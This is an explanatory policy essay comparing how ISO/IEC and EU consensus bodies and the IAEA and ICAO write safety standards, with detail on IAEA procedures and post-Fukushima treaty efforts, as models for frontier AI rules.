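# Nuclear and aviation safety standards as a model for frontier AI rules

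## Two ways to write an international safety standard

An international safety standard describes how to build, run or test something hazardous, in terms that many countries can use. Such standards exist for nuclear reactors, aircraft, food, ships and toys, and an international committee has been writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. Two kinds of organisation produce most international safety standards. In an intergovernmental standard-setter, states or their public authorities approve the text. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear safety and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for air travel. In a consensus body, national standards organisations vote on the text, and companies and other interested parties supply the experts. The two largest consensus bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)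 and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

Most work on AI standards has so far gone to consensus bodies. The European Union (EU) passed an AI law in 2024 and left much of its technical detail to Europe's consensus bodies. By late October 2026, they had delivered one of the standards the law relies on. Little of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers and politicians look to the IAEA and ICAO for a better way to write safety norms for these models.

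### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

The policy paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) starts from ISO's definition of a standard as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". A standard is not legally binding on its own. A regulation is a legal rule issued by a public authority, which can punish firms that break it. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that join, and it usually applies to firms only through the domestic laws those states then pass.

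Children's toys show how a standard can move from the first group into the second. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, uses them as an example. A committee writes down how durable a toy must be, how easily it may catch fire and which chemicals it may contain. A toy maker can ignore this standard until a law refers to it. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only the essential requirements, such as safety, and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a maker who follows the standard also obeys the law. Lawyers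 call this a "presumption of conformity", and a standard that can confer it a harmonised standard.

The toy maker may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by other means that the toy is safe. Most firms follow the standard because it is easier. Other laws name a standard and require firms to meet it.

Standard-setting bodies differ in who decides on the text and in the stringency, speed and uptake of their standards. Stringency is how much a standard demands beyond what firms or states already do. Speed covers both the first edition and later changes. Uptake is how far an international standard is adopted in national law and followed in practice. The toy standard has strong uptake because EU law backs it, regardless of the merits of the committee that wrote it.

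### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

Each country has one member in ISO and one in IEC, known as its national body. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) set out the working procedure, and this latest edition is the first to give both organisations a single set of rules. In each committee, some countries are participating members, which can vote at every stage, and others are observing members, which mainly follow the work.

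A project begins with a formal proposal, which can come from a national body, another committee, the committee's own secretariat, the central management or an outside organisation with the closest form of liaison. ISO and IEC therefore take their agenda from their members. The participating members vote on the proposal for 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. At least five of the countries in favour must also promise to provide experts, or four if the committee has 16 or fewer participating members. A country that votes no must give a reason, or its vote does not count.

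The countries then name experts to a working group. A project leader directs the drafting until the group agrees on a working draft. This becomes the committee draft, which goes to all the committee's members for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee has to answer every comment, and it may circulate several drafts before the chair decides that there is consensus.

Consensus here means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It does not require unanimity, and objectors have a right to be heard but no veto. The committee's leadership judges case by case which interests are important enough to count, so much depends on the chair. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the matter.

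All national bodies, including those outside the committee, then have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. If the text then needs technical changes, the national bodies normally vote again on a final draft, for six weeks and with the same thresholds. Otherwise the text goes straight to publication.

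The limit on negative votes can be harder to meet than the two-thirds rule. ISO listed 31 participating members in the joint AI committee in December 2020. If all 31 voted and no other country did, 21 votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but eight against would defeat the draft, so it would need 24 in favour.

These ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting drafting time. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, although it can grant one extension of up to a year. A standard that entered the work programme in December 2026 could therefore reach its final vote in December 2030 without breaking the rules. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* identifies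 this slowness as a particular problem for AI, where the technology changes much faster.

### Who pays, and who may read the result

A company that wants a say in a standard usually joins its national body, pays a membership fee and asks for a place in the national delegation. Camille Dornier, who followed AI standards for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described this route to Corporate Europe Observatory. A firm with branches in several countries can join the national body in each of them. One anonymous expert on the European AI committee recalled people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. This anecdote doesn't show how often such things happen, but Dornier also reported seeing experts from one company support each other from different national delegations.

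Employers, not ISO or IEC, pay for the experts' salaries and travel. A large company can do this for years, but a charity often cannot. In Europe, public money covers part of the shortfall. According to the European Commission, the EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. Such organisations can also obtain liaison status at ISO and IEC. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a committee must treat comments from liaison organisations like those of a national body, but these organisations have no vote.

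Membership fees and sales of the finished standards help fund the system. ISO and IEC earn royalties on their standards and keep most of them behind a paywall. This matters more when a law relies on a standard, because people may then have to pay to find out what the law requires. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the campaigning organisation Public.Resource.Org, that an overriding public interest justified the disclosure of harmonised standards. The Commission accepts that it must give access to a standard once the Official Journal refers to it, but does not accept the same duty for drafts and minutes, whose release it believes would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* pointed out in April 2026 that the court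 took no position on drafts and minutes.

### The joint AI committee and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC created their joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), in 2017. The American National Standards Institute, the US member of ISO, runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab is chair until the end of 2027. The programme covers basic terminology, data, trustworthiness and uses of AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020, and the catalogue in iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* listed 45 in April 2026.

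ISO's public page on SC 42 lists 26 outside organisations with the closest form of liaison. They include the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, as well as industry groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance. The page does not list the individual experts or their employers, so readers cannot tell from it what share of the drafting comes from AI companies.

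The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs itself. To comply, a firm must adopt a policy on AI and assign responsibility for it. The firm must also assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, choose measures against those risks, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the firm.

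ISO/IEC 42001 leaves much of the substance to the firm, which decides which of its activities the management system covers and how much risk it will accept. The firm may also leave out some of the controls listed in the standard if it writes down why. The standard sets no test that a model must pass and no level of dangerous capability at which development has to stop, so two developers with very different attitudes to risk could both be certified. A careless firm would have to become organised to meet the standard, but it requires rather little of a firm that already has a compliance department.

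The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could be used for the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems run a quality management system. It concluded that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in their aims and in what they meant by risk, and ruled the standard unsuitable. ISO's management standards treat risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a firm's own goals, whereas the AI Act focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

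### The European AI standards that arrived late

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write more suitable standards. These were to cover ten aspects of high-risk AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as education, employment or critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC consist of 34 national standards bodies, according to Euronews (2025), and had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

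CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing from October 2026. In October 2025 their boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package of measures. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, and asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

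On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, on quality management, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The other standards were still in development that month. By then the EU had already changed the law to delay its rules for high-risk AI, partly because the private committee writing the standards had not finished them. The rules will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

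The AI Act covers frontier AI in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards to support that chapter. Instead, the Commission points developers to a code of practice. Following the code can help a firm show that it complies with the Act, but does not give it the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

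Adam Leon Smith, in *What happened*, attributed the delay to the complexity of the work, the need to build consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered. A committee of government experts would have faced the same complexity and new requirements. The drafts also had problems with the level of technical detail and with how they fitted together, which Commission officials found when they reviewed all of them in February 2025.

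It is hard to establish who sits on JTC 21 because the committee's online platform lists no affiliation for each expert beyond the national body that appointed them. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who claimed to be involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The group found four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

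The European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different picture, citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness. In it, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures are incomplete, since the first covers only people who advertise their committee work online and the second only those who replied. A freelance consultant might also count as industry in one and as independent in the other. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told the campaign group that industry still supplied most participants, so a corporate majority at that time seems the safer reading. Influence also depends on who leads the work, and an association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, the only standard that has been through the whole process.

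Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman announced a request that the Commission make the standard-setting process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

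### Where governments and companies sit

The two kinds of body differ in who holds the vote, and several other differences follow from that.

| | ISO and IEC | IAEA and ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | National standards bodies, one per country | Governments, in the IAEA's Board of Governors and ICAO's Council |
| Who drafts | Working groups of experts, many of them from companies | Agency staff and experts, most of whom governments nominate |
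| Who pays | Employers pay the experts; membership fees and sales support the organisations | Member states fund the agencies and lend experts |
| Who may read the text free | Mostly nobody; readers buy a copy | Anyone, at the IAEA; ICAO has long sold copies of its standards |

The last row shows that state control does not guarantee free access.

The standards of the IAEA and ICAO are often called "non-commercial", which can mislead in a similar way. The label describes who decides, but industry still takes part. Companies that build reactors and aircraft hold much of the relevant knowledge, and their associations attend meetings as observers, who may comment but not vote. Both lobby the governments that do vote. ISO and IEC are non-profit associations, and public authorities also take part in consensus bodies. Some national standards bodies are government agencies. Seven Commission officials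 follow the work of JTC 21, where they can advise on the law but do not vote or draft. The government is the observer in such a committee, which is roughly the reverse of the IAEA's arrangement.

Still, there is a good case for leaving AI standards with ISO and IEC. Many of the people who know how to test a large AI model work for a company that builds one, and a committee without them could easily write requirements that nobody can carry out. The Commission defended industry's role in JTC 21 for this reason, and added that private firms will be the main users of the standards. Firms may also find it easier to adopt standards their own engineers helped write. Even Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of the system, cites the historians JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy, who credit committees of engineers with setting useful standards that governments were rarely willing to set.

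This route also does not need a treaty. SC 42 published its first six standards within about three years of its creation, and no parliament had to ratify them. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, member states should generally base their technical regulations on international standards where they exist. An SC 42 standard can therefore enter national law in much of the world through an agreement already in force.

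Intergovernmental bodies don't necessarily produce good standards either. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has sought a larger role in AI standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* repeats the criticism that weak procedures at the ITU led to poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including some major US companies, dropped out. It rates ISO and IEC as more promising venues for AI standards. If that criticism is fair, a vote by governments does little to make up for weak drafting and review.

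## How the IAEA writes its nuclear safety standards

The IAEA published its first safety standard, on the safe handling of radioisotopes, in 1958, a year after its founding. Nikolaki (2025), in *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards*, counted 133 standards as of March 2025, about a fifth of them under revision. Their subjects include reactor cores, radon in homes, and volcanoes near nuclear sites (IAEA, 2020).

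Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, empowers the agency to "establish or adopt" standards that protect health and minimise danger to life and property, in consultation with the UN bodies concerned. The IAEA applies the standards to its own operations and to projects that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. A state can also ask the agency to apply them to its other nuclear activities. The standards are otherwise voluntary, though many states build them into their own rules.

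### Principles, requirements and guides

The standards form three tiers. The top tier is a single IAEA document from 2006, the Safety Fundamentals, which contains one objective and ten principles. One principle gives the prime responsibility for safety to whoever runs the facility, and another requires an effective legal framework with an independent regulator. Others, such as preventing accidents and protecting future generations, are just as broad.

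The next tier, the Safety Requirements, consists of 14 documents. Seven are general and cover topics such as emergencies and the legal framework. The other seven cover particular facilities or activities, such as research reactors or the transport of radioactive material. Requirements use the word "shall". In *IAEA Specific Safety Requirements SSR-2/1(Rev.1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, Poghosyan (2025) described this tier as the "functional conditions required for safety". These requirements specify what a plant has to achieve but leave much of the engineering unspecified.

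The rest of the series is well over a hundred Safety Guides, which use "should" to recommend ways to meet the requirements. One long-standing requirement is that safety "shall be paramount" in the management system of an organisation that runs a nuclear facility. The IAEA's *GS-G-3.5 The Management System for Nuclear Installations* repeats this and gives advice on how to meet it and related requirements. For instance, senior management of the operating organisation "should be the sole source of operational direction for the installation".

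Suppose an electricity company lets its sales department give orders to the control room, which goes against the guide. The company could still argue that it puts safety first by other means, though not that safety may come second to sales, because the IAEA's long-term plan (2025) confirms that operators may meet the requirements through alternative measures. The EU's product laws similarly separate essential requirements from harmonised standards, but the same committees of government representatives review both the IAEA's requirements and its guides.

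### Who sits where

The IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, do much of the daily work. A technical officer manages each standard from proposal to publication, and a Coordination Committee of IAEA managers checks that the standard fits with the others.

Five review committees cover nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, every member state may nominate a senior representative to each committee. Representatives are expected to consult people at home and present a national view. A state can instead name a corresponding member, who receives all the papers and can comment in writing but generally doesn't attend. Each committee normally meets twice a year, for up to a week each time. States and observer organisations normally pay their own costs.

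A smaller body, the Commission on Safety Standards, oversees the five committees and settles issues that they cannot resolve. The IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards* limit membership to senior officials with responsibilities in national regulatory organisations. States nominate them, and the IAEA's Director General appoints them for four years. The Commission endorses each standard before final approval. The Director General then issues Safety Guides, while Fundamentals and Requirements go for approval to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states (IAEA, 2024).

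The Commission's 25 members all come from nuclear regulators, each in a different country, according to the Spanish regulator CSN (2025). The share of regulators on the review committees is harder to establish. Under the terms of reference, members need only be senior representatives, so a government could send someone from a ministry or a laboratory. The IAEA's *TRANSSC Membership* (2025) lists the transport committee's members by name and country, but not by employer. The list covers 62 states, nine of which have only corresponding members.

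The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry association that has been an IAEA observer for more than 20 years, describes the transport committee as made up of national regulators and observer organisations. According to its report on the June 2024 meeting, *IAEA 48th Transport Safety Standards Committee (TRANSSC 48)*, the state delegates included permanent representatives from the authorities responsible for transport safety, often accompanied by technical experts they had appointed. Regulators therefore probably dominate this committee, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of their share.

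The same list names 13 observer organisations. Five represent industry: the World Nuclear Association, the World Nuclear Transport Institute, the airline association IATA, one association for makers of radioactive sources and another for producers of tantalum and niobium. ISO is also an observer, and most of the rest are intergovernmental bodies such as ICAO.

Open membership also doesn't guarantee attendance. WNTI counted 71 member states on the transport committee in June 2024, but only 34 registered for the meeting. The others could still comment in writing.

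### The 14 steps

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), a manual better known as SPESS B, sets out the procedure and gives a minimum time for each step. Version 3.2 took effect on 31 March 2020.

| Step | What happens | Minimum time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical officer prepares a proposal | 1 |
| 2 | The Coordination Committee reviews the proposal | 0.5 |
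| 3 | The review committees approve the proposal | 3 |
| 4 | The Commission approves the proposal | 2.5 |
| 5 | Staff and outside experts write a draft | 2 to 12 |
| 6 | The Coordination Committee reviews the draft | 1 |
| 7 | The review committees clear the draft for comment | 3 |
| 8 | Member states comment | 5 to 7 |
| 9 | The technical officer deals with the comments | 1 |
| 10 | The Coordination Committee and a standards specialist review the new draft | 2 |
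| 11 | The review committees approve the new draft | 2 |
| 12 | Editors revise the text and the Commission endorses it | 4 |
| 13 | The Board of Governors approves the text, except for Safety Guides | 3.5 |
| 14 | The IAEA publishes the standard | 1 |

The first four steps take at least seven months and produce no draft. Their purpose is to decide whether the standard is needed. The technical officer must support the proposal with feedback on the existing standard or, for a new subject, an analysis of what the current standards leave out. The review committees and the Commission can each reject the proposal or send it back.

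For the drafting in step 5, the technical officer proposes outside experts, including some whom committee members suggested, and IAEA directors approve the choice. According to Nikolaki, the experts come from regulators, industry and other interested parties. Company engineers therefore help write nuclear standards, much as they do at ISO and IEC, but their draft must then pass through committees in which only states have members.

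The review committees look for consensus, and their terms of reference don't set a voting threshold like the two-thirds rule at ISO and IEC. Several committees may have to clear the same draft, and if they disagree, their chairs try to resolve the conflict. If the chairs cannot agree at step 7, the draft goes back to the Secretariat for more work.

In step 8, the IAEA sends every member state a diplomatic note and posts the draft on its website. States normally have 120 days to reply. Each should consult interested parties at home and combine their comments into a single response. The public can read the draft during this period, whereas the European Commission has resisted a general duty to release drafts of harmonised standards. The IAEA also publishes many of the committees' meeting reports on its *Review committees* page.

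In step 9, observers may also comment on the draft, but the technical officer must give precedence to member states' comments when the two conflict. ISO and IEC, by contrast, treat comments from liaison organisations and national bodies equally.

The precedence rule applies only where comments conflict, so a useful suggestion from an industry association can go straight into the text if no state disagrees. An industry view can also arrive as a state's comment, because governments are supposed to consult their own companies before they reply. The rule cannot stop a government from adopting its nuclear industry's position, but if other states object to that position, some government has to endorse it in its own name.

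The technical officer must then list all the comments and show how each was resolved. In step 11 the review committees check this work. Under the manual, they should discuss only how the officer handled the states' comments, so a state that raises a new objection at this point is probably too late. Step 12, when the Commission endorses the text, is not meant for new technical comments either. In step 13 the Board can still send the text back or end the process.

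The same manual covers the IAEA's guidance on nuclear security, which follows a partly separate route.

### How long a standard takes

The minimum times add up to between 31.5 and 43.5 months for a Safety Requirement. A Safety Guide skips the Board and needs between 28 and 40. (The manual gives four months for step 12 but breaks them down as 2 plus 2.5, so each total may be half a month too low.)

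The low figures are based on two months of drafting, the time the manual allows for an addendum. An addendum changes part of one or more existing standards, and only the changed parts go through review. A new standard or a thorough revision will usually be nearer the high figures.

The IAEA used addenda, the fast route for revising its standards, after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in March 2011. An action plan that September called for a review of the standards. According to the preface of the IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*, any revisions were to go through the existing process, but more efficiently. The Secretariat prepared changes to five sets of requirements together. The draft of this document had reached step 12 by July 2014, 34 months after the action plan. That period includes the time spent identifying what needed to change, but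 the Board still had to approve the result.

Ordinary projects can take much longer. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Global Safety Framework*, about a Commission meeting in April 2014, put the time from proposal to endorsement at up to five years, but some projects have exceeded this. The guide on monitoring radiation in the environment was already under revision in July 2020, and the Commission approved the new version only in December 2025. Two other guides, on emergency arrangements and on management systems, were also under revision in July 2020. GRS's *Safety Standards in development* (2025), a tracking list from a German nuclear safety organisation, still had both at step 9 in March 2025. Under the manual's minimum times, getting from that step to the Commission's endorsement takes at least eight months.

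Much of the delay comes from the meeting schedule. The review committees and the Commission normally meet twice a year, and the technical officer has to submit papers two months in advance. A project needs approval from the review committees three times and from the Commission twice. If a draft misses one meeting, it may wait half a year for the next. A project that keeps to the schedule can move faster. The IAEA's revised guide, *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2025), was out for comment in March 2025 and had reached step 11 by October. CSN (2026) reported that the Commission considered the guide at its 59th meeting, in 2026.

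ISO and IEC ballots and comment periods take about nine months by default, while the IAEA's steps other than drafting take at least 29.5 months for a Safety Requirement. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the IAEA's includes preparation, editing and publication, but nuclear standards still spend far more time in review. Consensus bodies can also take years once drafting is included, as the EU's late AI standards show.

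A Safety Guide takes only 3.5 months less to produce than a Safety Requirement, because it goes through every step except the Board's. Because Guides are a separate, lower tier, the IAEA can change detailed advice without changing the requirements that states may have copied into law.

### What "a high level of safety" means

In its 2025 plan, the IAEA describes its standards as an international consensus on "what constitutes a high level of safety". It also says technical requirements should be "high-level", meaning general. They should suit as many technologies as possible and meet the needs of all member states, some of which have no reactors and others dozens.

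A standard can be worded generally and still be strict. A requirement to put safety above everything else is about as demanding as a rule can be, but it is hard to tell when an operator has broken it. A numerical limit might be less demanding but much easier to check. National regulators have to decide what is good enough when the IAEA's text doesn't specify it, and two regulators may decide differently.

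The standards therefore go further beyond existing practice in some countries than in others. A state building its first reactor can adopt a complete set of requirements that it would have struggled to write alone. In December 2025 the head of the IAEA's safety department stressed the standards' value for such countries, according to CSN. An experienced regulator may already require most of what the standards contain, and a text that needs its agreement is unlikely to go far beyond its own rules.

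The plan also calls for standards that protect people "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities, innovative developments, or the conduct of activities" and that are stricter where the risk is greater. Regulators who write standards have to weigh safety against the burdens it imposes, as company engineers do.

A nuclear operator normally cannot set its own level of risk, as ISO/IEC 42001 lets AI firms do, because it needs a licence from a regulator that can reject how it interprets a requirement. The general wording of the IAEA's standards works partly because such regulators exist.

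### Stability and speed in the 2025 plan

The long-term plan, which the Commission approved in May 2025, keeps the three tiers and calls for the upper two to remain largely stable, since states are most likely to incorporate these texts into national regulations. A state that has just rewritten its rules to match a requirement will not welcome a new version two years later. The IAEA should add new overarching requirements only when the approach to a subject changes significantly or when something new needs attention.

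The process should also be "flexible and agile enough" to respond to new science and technology. The plan proposes to match the time spent on a standard to its novelty, complexity and importance for safety. A small correction would no longer need the same treatment as a new set of reactor requirements. For emerging technologies, the plan proposes using less formal publications more often until there is enough experience to support a guide.

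It also changes the reason for starting a revision. The IAEA should decide based on the safety significance of the proposed changes or the pace of developments in the field, not the age of the document. Even a recent standard may need revision if the technology has changed. If a review finds no need for changes, the IAEA records that result and leaves the standard as it is, even if it is old.

In December 2025 the IAEA's Safety Standards Commission agreed that the agency should review its standards every five years, according to the Russian regulator Rostekhnadzor (*Rostechnadzor delegation takes part in 58th meeting of IAEA Safety Standards Commission*, 2025). These reviews need not lead to revisions. The Commission also supported proposals to replace two stages of document review with one, cut the review period from 120 to 60 days and use AI to help process documents.

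These proposals had not yet been added to the manual. WNTI's *Suggestions for improving the IAEA SPESS B process*, a survey for members of the Commission and the review committees, was open until 13 February 2026. Removing either step 7 or step 11 would save two or three months by the manual's figures, and the shorter comment period would save about two more. A new Safety Requirement with a full year of drafting would still take about three years.

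## How far states accept nuclear safety standards after Chernobyl and Fukushima

The IAEA's safety standards bind only the agency's own operations and the projects it assists. In autumn 2024, ten senior regulators from several countries reviewed the agency's internal radiation safety rules (World Nuclear News, *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*). No international authority can force governments to adopt the standards (Bloomberg, *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*, October 2014). But almost every country with nuclear power lets foreign officials question its safety record, and some have changed their rules as a result.

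### Why states accept outside scrutiny

The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. The accident displaced more than 300,000 people, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Other governments, which had no say over Soviet reactors, had to decide whether milk and vegetables in their own countries were safe to eat.

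An accident also costs the nuclear industry money in countries that the fallout never reaches. The Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011 forced about 160,000 people to flee and led Japan to shut down all its nuclear plants. By 2014, the French power company EDF was spending about €10 billion on extra safety features for its 59 reactors. EDF therefore has a financial interest in how well Japan's regulator does its job.

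On this argument from mutual dependence, states accept outside scrutiny because each of them has something to lose from a careless regulator elsewhere.

### The conventions of 1986 and 1994

The first treaties after Chernobyl placed few obligations on states and did not cover how they design or run their reactors. States adopted two conventions in September 1986, five months after the accident. The Early Notification Convention obliges a state to warn others promptly of an accident whose radiation may cross its borders, and the Assistance Convention sets out how states request and offer help. The first took effect within about a month and the second in February 1987. By the end of 2024, the first had 134 parties and the second had 129, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025).

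States did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996. It is legally binding and covers civil nuclear power plants on land, but its duties are broad and it does not make the IAEA's standards compulsory. It relies mainly on peer review. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR (2026), explains that each party must report every three years on how it complies. The other parties then review the report.

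For the Convention on Nuclear Safety's April 2026 meeting, governments had to submit their reports by 1 September 2025, send each other written questions by mid-December and answer them by mid-March. They asked 5,481 questions and left 79 unanswered, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026). In Vienna they split into seven groups, each with a mix of countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each group discussed its members' reports and agreed by consensus on a review of each country. A country can presumably get criticism of itself softened, since it belongs to the group that has to agree.

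Of the 98 parties, 13 submitted no report, 11 did not attend the meeting and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their failure to report is weak evidence about the safety of working reactors. Bangladesh is more worrying, because it is building its first plant and was one of three parties that did not answer the questions put to them. The parties acknowledged that poor participation makes the review less effective, but their remedies were encouragement and training.

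Publicity could put some pressure on a government that neglects safety, but the process has long been secretive. A former French envoy, Jean-Pierre Clausner, called its opacity "shocking" in 2005, according to documents that Bloomberg obtained. Under the current, more open rules, the IAEA posts each national report online 90 days after the meeting unless the country concerned objects. Twelve parties had already published theirs on the IAEA's website by the 2026 meeting.

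Peer review also depends on agreement about which state is responsible for a plant. Russia has taken control of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant and tried to report on it under the Convention. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this attempt on the grounds that only Ukraine may report on the plant.

### What Fukushima changed in the Safety Requirements

The IAEA published its revised requirements for the design of nuclear power plants in 2016, about five years after Fukushima. Its review had found "no significant areas of weakness" in the old text and led to only a small set of amendments, according to Poghosyan.

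Several of these amendments address problems that Fukushima exposed. Engineers design a plant to withstand a chosen set of hazards, called the design basis, which might include a tsunami up to a certain height. The revised text requires equipment that is the last protection against a large or early release of radioactivity to have enough margin to withstand hazards worse than the design basis. If such a hazard could cut the plant off from its usual means of shedding heat, the plant needs an alternative. Where several reactors share a site, each must have its own safety systems. Designers must also strengthen power supplies and the cooling of spent fuel, and provide ways to connect portable equipment.

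The revised document also requires designers to "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that would lead to a large or early radioactive release, meaning that the sequence must be physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. The requirement is strict, but regulators still have to judge what counts as extremely unlikely.

The IAEA found no serious weakness in its own standards. The finding was convenient for the agency, but evidence from Japan gives it some support. The Associated Press's *Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) reported that official investigations blamed the Fukushima disaster partly on a failure to keep up with international safety standards. Stricter standards would have done little, because Japan was not applying the existing ones.

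### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed adding stricter duties to Article 18 of the Convention, the article on design and construction. The proposed text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required plants to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid "releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The same objectives would have applied to existing plants, to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements". The word "appropriate" left some room for judgement, but countries with old reactors would have had a treaty obligation to upgrade them.

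At the spring 2014 review meeting, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. US officials felt ambushed by the vote. By October the United States, which generates the most nuclear power, and Russia, which exports the most reactors, were working to block the amendment. Bloomberg based this account on eight unnamed European and American diplomats, and US officials confirmed that their delegation had sided with Russia. Relations between the two countries were then at their worst since the Cold War because of the crisis in Ukraine.

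Cost was one reason for the opposition. US utilities expected to spend about $3 billion on portable generators and cooling reserves for about 100 reactors, or $30 million each. In France, EDF's spending of €10 billion (about $13 billion at the time) came to roughly $220 million per reactor, part of it for a "hardened core" around each reactor that included bunkers for back-up power. US plants were already struggling to compete with cheap natural gas, and an international rule closer to the French approach would have made their upgrades look inadequate.

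Opponents also argued that the amendment would stall in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, accepted that many governments could not have ratified it for domestic reasons. Some countries also found the proposed duty to upgrade old plants technically unclear.

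Switzerland might have won a vote, with support from countries that had no nuclear plants and from those whose laws already contained similar rules. Wanner thought that forcing a vote would have been counterproductive, because the opponents could have declined to ratify the result, leaving their reactors outside the stricter rules.

The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, and its president, the Argentine ambassador Rafael Grossi, told the delegates that consensus on the amendment was impossible. They adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead, on the same day and without opposition. It contains three principles:

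- New plants should be designed, sited and built to prevent accidents and to avoid early releases of radioactivity or releases large enough to require long-term protective measures.
- Operators should regularly reassess existing plants throughout their lives and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time.
- National rules should take the relevant IAEA safety standards into account.

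The Declaration is not legally binding, and its principles guide the parties only "as appropriate". Bloomberg called the outcome a defeat for the Swiss, who had wanted to require operators to install back-up systems that could contain contamination. ENSI called it a success, and Wanner pointed out that the Declaration was more specific than the Swiss text in places, such as on early releases and regular reassessments. Both descriptions are fair, since the Swiss got most of the content they wanted but could not make it binding.

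The Declaration had the practical advantage of needing no ratification, unlike an amendment. Governments agreed to cover its principles in their national reports from the next review meeting onwards, and in April 2026 they recorded that the reports were still in line with the principles. This is limited evidence of acceptance, because the governments were describing reports they had written themselves.

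### The European Union's binding directive

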